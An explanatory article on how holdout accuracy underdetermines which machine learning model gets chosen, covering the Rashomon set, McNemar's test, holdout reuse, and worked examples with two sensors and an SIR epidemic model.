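# Underdetermination of model selection by holdout performance in machine learning

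## Learning pipelines, holdout tests and underdetermination

In machine learning, developers build programs from examples instead of writing the rules by hand. A developer collects examples with known answers and runs a training procedure on some of them. This produces a model, a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an answer, such as "cat" or "will repay". The developer then tests the model on the holdout set, which consists of examples kept out of training. The share of these that the model labels correctly is its holdout accuracy. When there are several candidate models, developers usually keep the one with the highest holdout accuracy.

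Holdout accuracy often isn't enough to choose a model, because many models can reach the same score and still contradict one another on inputs outside the holdout set, and sometimes on inputs inside it. Which model goes into use may then depend on an assumption the developer built into the training method, a default setting that nobody thought about, or the random seed for the training run. Philosophers of science call this kind of situation underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well.

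### From data to a finished model

A learning pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model: the data preparation, the model class, the training procedure and the rule for selecting the result. MNIST, a dataset from 1998, provides a small example. It contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with its digit, zero to nine. A developer first decides how to scale and centre the images. She then picks a model class, perhaps neural networks of a certain size, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels of the training images. Usually she repeats this with different settings and keeps the run that scores best.

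Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the outcome of model selection as S(H, D), where D is the dataset, S is the selection process, and H stands for the choices made during that process. A developer who repeats the process on the same D with a different H can get a different model, and both models may pass the same test.

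That test is a piece of statistical estimation. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, lay out its logic. The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the n holdout examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the answer f(xᵢ) is when the true label is yᵢ. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is one minus the holdout accuracy. The developer wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss over all the data the source could produce. Nobody has all of that data, so the developer uses the empirical error as an estimate.

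The substitution is sound only under three conditions. First, the holdout examples must be independent of the models, so nobody may train on them. Second, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, meaning one range of possible examples with fixed frequencies. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Third, there must be enough examples for the average to be close to the truth. Practitioners usually aim for the second condition by shuffling one dataset and splitting it in two, so that the training and holdout examples share a source.

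If the conditions hold, a good holdout score justifies expecting the model to be about as accurate on more data of the same kind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A model with 95 per cent holdout accuracy will get about one new case in twenty wrong, but the score doesn't show which ones. The contract also doesn't cover data from a different source. If every image in both halves of a medical dataset came from one hospital's scanner, the score applies to future patients at that scanner, but not necessarily to patients at a second hospital with a different machine.

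### The "iron rule"

Holdout scoring became the norm partly because of how research was funded. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had funded artificial intelligence for years based on large promises, with little way to tell whether anyone was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the agency responded in the late 1980s with what became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers got a concrete prediction problem and public training data, and the agency had their models scored on unseen data. A modern benchmark has the same parts plus a public leaderboard.

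Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the fullest recent account of the method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He describes it as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, ranking the models on the test set (another name for the holdout set) and letting the builders compete. Hardt calls benchmark competition the "iron rule" of machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that, under this rule, a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the rule to a single pipeline, where only models with strong holdout performance are accepted, whatever assumptions went into training.

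Researchers can build a model however they like, but it is judged strictly by its holdout score. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the benchmark as the only mechanism that moderates what is otherwise a free-for-all. Choices that raise the score therefore tend to spread, while those that lower it tend to disappear. Nothing checks a choice that leaves the score unchanged, even if it changes the model a great deal.

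Hardt defends benchmarks, but in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems he accepts a long list of complaints about them and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. His scientific case for benchmarks is that model rankings can hold across datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet, the dominant image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, in scale and number of classes but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on ImageNot from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

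This is decent evidence that the competition promotes better methods, but even a perfectly stable ranking cannot separate two models with the same score. Hardt also doubts that the stability extends to large language models. Their developers train them on huge crawls of the web, and outsiders, perhaps even the developers themselves, cannot say how much test-like material the crawls contained. The independence condition may therefore not hold. He suggests training every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

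### Two kinds of underdetermination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes holist underdetermination from contrastive underdetermination.

Holist underdetermination is uncertainty about which assumption to give up after a prediction fails. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science working around 1900, argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They need background assumptions to derive any prediction from it, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also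 tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, but this failed, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly. Similarly, a machine learning model may perform badly in use because of mislabelled training data, a poor architecture or a holdout set from the wrong source, and the bad performance does not by itself identify the cause.

Contrastive underdetermination is the possibility that other theories fit a body of evidence just as well as a given theory does. The encyclopedia's textbook example is a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The bill gives only one equation, a + 2·o = 10, for two unknowns, the number of apples (a) and the number of oranges (o).

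Defenders of the contrastive thesis often argue that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and that each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this argument, because scientists who work on fundamental theory are rarely just fitting curves to points. The warning loses most of its force in machine learning, where training procedures do fit functions to data points. The philosopher Larry Laudan raises a separate objection, that such arguments treat every logically possible alternative as equally reasonable.

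Choosing among models with equal holdout scores is what Freiesleben and colleagues call a contrastive problem, in which several jointly incompatible models agree equally well with the data and with what the developer knows about the domain. Two models are incompatible if they give different answers to at least one possible input, because they cannot both be right about that input. Two neural networks with different weights are therefore compatible if their outputs agree on every possible input.

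Some cases of underdetermination in physics are harder to resolve. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at constant speed in some direction, so no observation can decide between the two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), on the interpretation of neural networks, mentions the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but agree on every experiment. In machine learning, incompatible models differ over an output, and in principle someone can find the right label for that input. In the encyclopedia's terms, most such cases would be transient underdetermination, relative to the evidence available now, rather than permanent underdetermination by all possible evidence. But some labels never become available, such as whether an applicant turned down by a bank would have repaid.

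Two models can be equally accurate on a holdout set and still disagree on many of its examples. Suppose the set has 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and each model gets 100 wrong. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 200 examples. Researchers call the set of models whose performance is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

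### Intent, convention and arbitrariness

When models tie on the holdout score, the choices in H determine which one is selected. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the differences among equally good models and proposes the Intent-Convention-Arbitrariness framework for sorting these choices.

An intentional choice is one a developer makes on purpose, understanding its effect. She might add a penalty during training to reduce a known bias against some group, or use a simple model class so that people can understand how the model makes predictions. Such choices help her get the kind of model she wants without training dozens of candidates. If she uses a particular pretrained model because it is the only one available, the choice is not intentional, even if she knows exactly what the model will do.

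Developers make conventional choices, such as popular architectures and default settings, out of habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives, without knowing how those choices affect the model. Ganesh and colleagues also count off-the-shelf fairness tools that a developer applies without understanding them. Unlike individual accidents, conventions can make models from separate organisations alike, because many developers follow the same ones. A person whom one system wrongly rejects may then be wrongly rejected by others too.

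A developer cannot predict how an arbitrary choice will affect the finished model. The standard example is the random seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Before training, she has no reason to expect seed 17 to suit loan applications better than seed 18. She can only train with several seeds and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation for large models and risks overfitting to the data used for the comparison.

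Freiesleben and colleagues use the three categories in an argument about people's right to contest automated decisions, but they sort choices slightly differently. They list model classes, regularization (penalties that keep a model simple) and hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust) as choices that draw on domain knowledge. Their example of a convention is the learning rate (the size of each training step). Ganesh and colleagues put popular hyperparameters under convention when the developer has not checked that they suit the task, and arbitrary variations of hyperparameters under arbitrariness.

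The discrepancy is less serious than it looks, because few choices belong wholly to one category. A developer may keep the learning rate that came with her software, lower it because she has seen training become unstable, or try five values and keep whichever does best. She may also combine these approaches by picking the range on good grounds, picking the grid of values from habit, and choosing between two tied values because one had a lucky run. Ganesh and colleagues state that every choice mixes the three factors. The categories therefore describe how much a developer knew and intended, and research can move a choice from one category to another by showing what a familiar default does. They offer the framework as groundwork for ethnographic studies of developers, which could show how the factors mix in real projects.

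Any of these choices can give a pipeline an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it return some models rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A developer may build the bias in deliberately or inherit it from a default. The term usually refers to a property of the learning method. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), for instance, treats the goal as translating desired biases into architectures, optimisers and initialisation schemes.

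Some papers also use "inductive bias" for a property of the trained model, which causes confusion. D'Amour and colleagues refer to the inductive biases that a trained model encodes, meaning the structure that governs how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that trained language models tend towards rougher functions than people would expect, and discusses how further training can shift such tendencies.

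In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues use "inductive bias" in an intermediate sense. They apply the standard definition to an already trained model, giving it small new datasets and looking at which functions it tends to learn from them. One of their models predicted planetary orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, the force law implied by its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's.

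### A worked example with two features

A linear model with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose a machine has two sensors, and in all the data collected so far, the second reading is exactly twice the first. The label equals the first reading, so a typical example is the input (3, 6) with the label 3. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the two readings, and training has to find w1 and w2.

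Because x2 = 2·x1 throughout, the prediction reduces to (w1 + 2·w2)·x1. It is correct whenever

w1 + 2·w2 = 1

This equation has the same form as the shopping bill, with a different total, but its solutions can include fractions and negative numbers. They form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. Every model on the line fits the training set perfectly, as well as any holdout set from the same source, however large. Azizan and Hassibi (2018) describe the general case in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*. When a model has more weights than there are data points, infinitely many settings of the weights typically fit the data exactly, and the optimisation algorithm determines which one the developer gets.

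One way to choose is to prefer small weights, but the result depends on how size is measured. Minimizing the sum of squares, w1² + w2², gives (0.2, 0.4), the point on the line nearest to zero. Minimizing the sum of absolute values, |w1| + |w2|, gives (0, 0.5). A unit of weight on the second feature adds twice as much to the prediction as a unit on the first, so putting all the weight on the second feature gives the smallest sum, 0.5, compared with 0.6 for (0.2, 0.4).

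Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, involves no explicit rule of this sort. It starts from some weights and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that reduces the error. In the version that processes one example at a time (stochastic gradient descent), with squared error, each step is

new w = old w + η · (label − prediction) · x

where η is the learning rate. Every input x in the data is a multiple of (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along that one direction. The quantity 2·w1 − w2 therefore keeps its starting value for the whole run. From a start at zero it stays 0, and the only perfect model with 2·w1 − w2 = 0 is (0.2, 0.4). From the random start (1, −1) it stays 3, which leads to (1.4, −0.2).

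With η = 0.1 and the example (1, 2), label 1, the starting weights in the second run give a prediction of −1, which is 2 too low. The first step adds (0.2, 0.4) to the weights, giving (1.2, −0.6). The prediction is now 1 too low, so the next step adds (0.1, 0.2), giving (1.3, −0.4). The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (1.4, −0.2).

Azizan and Hassibi prove that, for linear models that can fit their data exactly, stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the exact solution closest to its starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, a case that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also derives. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this dependence on the starting weights, which contain a component that the data do not influence and that training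 leaves unchanged.

Now the second sensor breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 1. The new input is (1, 0), so each model's prediction is its w1.

| How the pipeline picks a model | Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction on (1, 0) | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares, because the developer wants both sensors to share the weight | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | Intentional |
| Smallest sum of absolute values, because she expects few features to matter | (0, 0.5) | 0 | Intentional |
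| Gradient descent from zero, because that is the default | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | Conventional |
| Gradient descent from the random start (1, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.4 | Arbitrary |

The four procedures yield three distinct models. All three predict every holdout set perfectly, but their answers range from 0 to 1.4. Any other answer is also possible, because for any number c, the weights (c, (1 − c)/2) fit all the data and predict c. In every example, the label equals both the first reading and half the second reading. The first rule gives an answer of 1 and the second gives 0. The data support the two rules equally, and none of the four procedures returns the weights (1, 0) that express the first.

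The last column of the table depends on the stated reasons. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) notes the popularity of methods that minimize the sum of absolute values, and a developer who uses one only for that reason is following a convention. A developer who has read Azizan and Hassibi's proof may start from zero to get the smallest sum of squares. That choice is intentional, even though a colleague who kept the default would run the same computation and get the same model. Starting from a random point is usually a convention, and only the particular draw (1, −1) is arbitrary.

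A deliberately chosen penalty can also remove the influence of an accidental starting point. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that with a small penalty on the sum of squared weights, gradient descent ends close to the solution with the smallest such sum, wherever it starts. In the sensor example, let the average squared first reading be 1, and add 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. Every start then leads to weights of about (0.1996, 0.3992), which make predictions on ordinary data 0.2 per cent too small. These results do not automatically carry over to neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights, and Azizan and Hassibi describe their own arguments for that case as speculative.

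A larger holdout set would not help with the broken sensor, because the second reading is twice the first in every example from the original source. A single labelled example from a machine with the fault would determine both weights. If its input is (1, 0), its label gives w1, and the equation w1 + 2·w2 = 1 then gives w2.

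## How small a difference a holdout test can detect

A holdout test can fail to distinguish the accuracy of two models for two reasons. Their true accuracies, over everything the data source could produce, may differ by less than the test can detect, in which case more labelled examples from that source would show which model is better. Or the models may be equally accurate over the whole source, and no number of such examples would separate them, even if they give different answers to many inputs. A developer can't tell from two nearly equal scores which case she is in, but she can calculate how large a difference her test was able to detect.

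### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is p, and a developer scores it on n independent examples. Each example counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent ones divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

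SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is 90 per cent accurate and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, so this model will usually score between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent. The standard error is about 0.95 points with 1,000 examples and 3 points with 100.

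If two models were scored on separate holdout sets, their sampling errors would be independent, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 0.42 points in the 10,000-example case. Developers normally reduce this error by scoring both models on the same examples. An unusually hard batch of examples then lowers both scores, so much of its effect on the difference cancels out.

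### McNemar's paired test

McNemar's test takes advantage of this pairing by ignoring every example on which both models are right or both are wrong. Consider two models near 90 per cent on 10,000 examples:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 8,600 | 410 |
| A wrong | 390 | 600 |

Model A scores 90.1 per cent and model B scores 89.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from the 800 examples on which only one of them is right, with A right on 410 and B on 390. If the models were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be the one that is right on each of those examples, like a fair coin toss. The number of heads in 800 tosses has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of about 14, so 410 is unremarkable.

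With b for the examples that only A gets right and c for those that only B gets right, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (410 − 390)²/800 = 0.5

For equally accurate models, the statistic averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 per cent of tests. By convention, a difference is significant if the statistic exceeds 3.84. Here it is far lower, and equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. With 800 examples that only one model gets right, A would have to be right on 428 and the other model on 372 for the difference to be significant, which is an accuracy gap of 0.56 points.

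The models may still differ in accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 0.35 points in B's favour to 0.75 points in A's favour, so either could be better.

### How many examples a small gap needs

Let q be the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, and δ the true gap in accuracy. When δ is small, the standard error of the measured gap is close to √(q/n). The measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose the developer also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the gap is real. The measured gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one in 20 per cent of tests, so the true gap has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

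n ≈ 7.85 · q/δ²

The gap appears squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of examples. With q at 8 per cent, as in the example above, the requirements are:

| True gap in accuracy | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 6,280 |
| 0.5 points | 25,100 |
| 0.2 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 628,000 |

If A really is 0.2 points better than B, a test with 10,000 examples has only about an 11 per cent chance of a significant result. It can reliably detect gaps of about 0.8 points or more. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images and the same q, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 0.35 points.

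Detecting a given gap takes fewer examples when the models rarely disagree. If q were 2 per cent instead of 8, about 39,000 examples would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 points. A developer can also save work by labelling only the inputs on which the models disagree, because the others do not affect the gap.

Researchers often skip these calculations. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures across machine learning. One recurring problem they list is test sets too small to detect the difference between two models, which lead researchers to mistake random variation for an improvement.

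### Fifty training runs on medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often this happens in medical imaging. They combined five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) with four neural network architectures, which makes 20 settings. For each run, they took a network already trained on ImageNet, gave it a new last layer with random weights and trained the whole network on the medical images. They did 50 runs per setting, changing only the random seed for the last layer.

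Lockfisch and colleagues first computed a confidence interval for each model's error rate and checked whether it overlapped with that of the best model in the same setting. Only two of the 1,000 models had intervals that did not overlap. This is partly because some holdout sets were small. The breast ultrasound data had 78 validation images (holdout images for choosing among models). With the ResNet50 architecture, the best model got 5.1 per cent of them wrong, and another model would have needed an error rate of 21.8 per cent to count as worse. On the 10,832 retinal validation images, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points was enough. The method is also conservative, as they acknowledge, and it ignores the fact that all the models were tested on the same images.

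McNemar's test does use it. Lockfisch and colleagues first used the test to compare the original model, which they had used to choose the learning rate, with the other 49. They report that 85 to 100 per cent of the 49 were statistically indistinguishable from the original on validation data, although three of the 20 settings in their table are below that range, at 83.7, 83.7 and 61.2 per cent. The percentages fell when they used the best of the 50 models as the reference instead. The largest drop on validation data was for abdominal CT scans with the ConvNeXt architecture, where 42 of the 49 models (85.7 per cent) were indistinguishable from the original but only 8 (16.3 per cent) were indistinguishable from the best.

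The contrast arises because the two reference models lie at different points in the range of scores. The first model was fairly typical, so most of the others were only slightly better or worse. The best model was at the top of the range and therefore further from most of them. Being indistinguishable is also not transitive, since a test may fail to separate A from B and B from C but still separate A from C. A count of "equally accurate" models therefore depends on which model the developer compares them with, and a high count around a typical model does not mean that all 50 are interchangeable.

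Some of the best model's lead must be luck, because these particular images happened to suit it. McNemar's test doesn't account for this, since it assumes that nobody chose the models by looking at the results. If all 50 models were equally accurate and differed from one another at similar rates, the test would still wrongly separate about 30 per cent of them from the top scorer, leaving about 70 per cent indistinguishable from it. For the abdominal CT models, only 16.3 per cent were indistinguishable, so the models probably did differ in true accuracy. The validation set could rule out most of these models but could not identify a single best one. In every other setting, too, at least some models remained indistinguishable from the best. Models that did well on the validation images often did poorly on the separate test images, and vice versa.

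The choice among the remaining models can affect patients. With ConvNeXt on blood cells, the 50 models were unanimous on 98.8 per cent of the test images, but with EfficientNetB2 on breast ultrasounds, they were unanimous on only half.

### The best of many runs

The best run's holdout score overstates its true accuracy on average, even if every run is evaluated properly. Suppose a developer trains 50 models that all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 8 per cent of examples. On a holdout set of 10,000 examples, their scores will scatter around a common value with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above that value, so the top model will score about 90.45 per cent on average. On new data, its expected accuracy is 90 per cent, the same as that of the other models.

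The developer can correct for this inflation if she knows how many models she compared, or she can score the winner on fresh data. In this example the inflation doesn't make her choice worse, because all the models are equally good. When models differ in quality, a lucky score can lead her to pick a worse one.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often that happens when developers search for good training settings. They reanalysed search records from seven earlier projects that had both validation scores and scores on a separate test set, looking for cases where the search had moved to a setting with a better validation score but worse test performance than an earlier choice. Among searches that had made a measurable improvement at some point, about 60 per cent showed no such loss. In about 10 per cent, the loss was so severe that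 the final choice did worse on the test data than the first setting tried. One project showed almost no loss, while in two others more than half of the searches had some.

### Repeated use of one holdout set

In all the calculations so far, the models did not depend on the holdout set. In practice, developers see a score, change the model and try again. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a model modified in response to a holdout score is no longer independent of the holdout data. Its holdout score may then keep improving while its true accuracy does not.

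Whether models are designed in response to earlier test scores matters more than the number of models alone. For models fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that a single score on 10,000 examples is within 1.4 points of its true value. For a thousand models, all the scores are within 2.3 points, and for a million, within 3.0 points. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) therefore finds little cause for concern when an experimenter designs all her models before scoring any of them.

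The worst-case inflation is much larger if she can see each score before designing the next model. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an attack that can raise the score of the i-th model by an amount proportional to √(i/N), where N is the size of the test set. On a yes-or-no task, the attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50 per cent and combines them by majority vote. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, √(i/N) is about 0.32, so the inflation could be tens of percentage points, even though the resulting model would do no better than chance on new data.

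A developer can produce the same effect without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points for a holdout set of this size, but it does not apply here because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the features.

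Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout to prevent this. The developer no longer sees the holdout set or its exact scores. When she asks about a model, the algorithm compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so she learns almost nothing new about the holdout data. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. According to Hardt, the number of times a developer can safely use the holdout set then grows roughly as the square of the set's size.

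In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, but the researchers set the threshold at 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. That error is small enough to detect a false accuracy of 63 per cent on noise, but much too large to choose between models at 90.1 and 89.9 per cent.

### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Researchers initially expected holdout reuse to cause serious problems. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper from the same group, cited as an example Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Competitors see their scores on one holdout set throughout the contest, and a second, previously unused set decides the final ranking. The paper stated that comparing scores on the two sets often revealed significant overfitting.

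Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) checked this on more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Liao and colleagues report similar findings for MNIST, ImageNet and several other benchmarks after up to a decade of reuse. They caution that most of the studies concern classification and tasks with numerical answers may be more vulnerable. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, also accepts that overfitting through reuse was not the main problem with these benchmarks.

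The gap between theory and practice has several explanations. Ordinary developers are not trying to attack the test set. Models trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions give much less information about the holdout labels than a thousand unrelated ones would. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test set is harder to exploit when there are many possible labels.

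Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing training settings on the test set raises the test score. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, including the random seed, then compared the test score of the combination with the best validation score to that of the combination with the best test score. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset of sentence pairs, the gain was about 1.0 to 1.6 points. In 48 per cent of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, almost always because both methods picked the same settings.

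The architectures' rankings barely changed. On MRPC, two adjacently ranked architectures that differed by 0.30 points swapped places, but a single architecture's score typically varied by more than 1.3 points between runs. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and encourage researchers to report it openly.

The experiment supports this for a short random search, but it did not cover searches that learn from earlier scores or many groups reusing one test set over several years. Small gains can also change the ranking of nearly tied models. When both were tuned on validation data, a ResNet scored 93.61 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a VGG network scored 93.58. Tuning on the test set raised the VGG network's score to 93.71, so tuning only that network on the test set would reverse their order. Decades of benchmark use therefore give good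 evidence that large score differences are real, but they do not make differences of a tenth of a point reliable.

### When more data cannot break the tie

Additional fresh data reduces all the problems above. If A is truly 0.2 points better than B and q is 8 per cent, the McNemar statistic averages about 1.5 with 10,000 examples and about 51 with a million. If the models are equally accurate, it averages 1 at any sample size. A million examples would then give the developer a very precise estimate of zero difference, but no basis for choosing between the models.

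Two unrelated models are unlikely to have exactly the same true accuracy. Exact ties arise more naturally when models agree on almost everything the source produces and differ on other inputs, like the two-sensor models that gave different predictions only when a sensor broke. D'Amour and colleagues give a more realistic example from epidemiology, in which the models agree about the early weeks of an epidemic but disagree about the rest of it.

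They use the standard SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The numbers change over time according to

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. In the second equation, the first term represents new infections and the second term represents recoveries.

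Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1. The second equation then simplifies to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I, which is exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. This rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. A disease that spreads fast and is over quickly can produce the same curve as one that spreads slowly and lasts longer.

The forecasts diverge later, as the supply of susceptible people runs down. Infections peak when new infections equal recoveries, which happens when S/N = 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from a start with almost nobody infected gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

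peak = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

Three pairs of values show how much this can vary:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/D | βD | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 a day | 1.3 | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 a day | 2.5 | about 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 a day | 4 | about 40% |

Suppose the epidemic starts with 10 infected people in a city of a million. After two weeks, the first pair predicts about 659 current infections and the other two about 666. The predictions differ slightly because a few people have already stopped being susceptible, but nobody could detect a 1 per cent difference in real case counts. Holding out some of the early days as a test set would not help, since all three models would predict those days equally well. A hospital planner would still need to know whether to expect 30,000 or 400,000 people to be infected at the same time.

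D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit the model to early case counts simulated from the SIR equations, so the model class was exactly right. As with the two sensors, the result still depended on where training started, here the initial value of D. When they drew the initial values from a different distribution, they got a different range of forecasts. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar holdout performance, as this one could.

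Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using other evidence. Studies of patients can show how long people remain infectious, and surveys of social contacts help estimate β. If patients are infectious for about five days, a growth rate of 0.3 a day implies that β is 0.5, and the model forecasts a peak of about 23 per cent.

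## The set of equally accurate models and how far its members conflict

The three epidemic models above belong to a much larger family of models that fit the early case counts about equally well. Researchers need a rule for which models belong to such a family before they can measure how large it is or how badly its members conflict.

### Defining the Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" into modelling in 2001 to describe problems in which many good models have similar error rates. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) write in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that he meant it as a warning about explanations. If several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations of what produced the data, a researcher who looks at only one model has no grounds for believing its explanation.

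Later work turned the effect into a set with an exact boundary. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the usual form:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of model f on the dataset, L* is the lowest loss of any model in F, and ε is a tolerance the researcher picks. In the two-sensor example, if the average squared first reading is 1, the average squared error is (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)² and L* is 0. With ε = 0, the Rashomon set is the line w1 + 2·w2 = 1. With ε = 0.0001, it widens to a strip on which w1 + 2·w2 lies between 0.99 and 1.01.

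Definitions of the set vary. Marx and colleagues measure the tolerance from a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use a multiplicative tolerance instead of an additive one, so a model qualifies if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times the reference model's. If the reference model has zero loss, only other models with zero loss qualify. Ganesh and colleagues compare models in pairs and group two together only if they are close on every metric the developer cares about, such as accuracy and the rate of false alarms.

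*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the measured amount of conflict varies considerably depending on whether the set contains models with near-optimal loss, ranking of cases or calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies).

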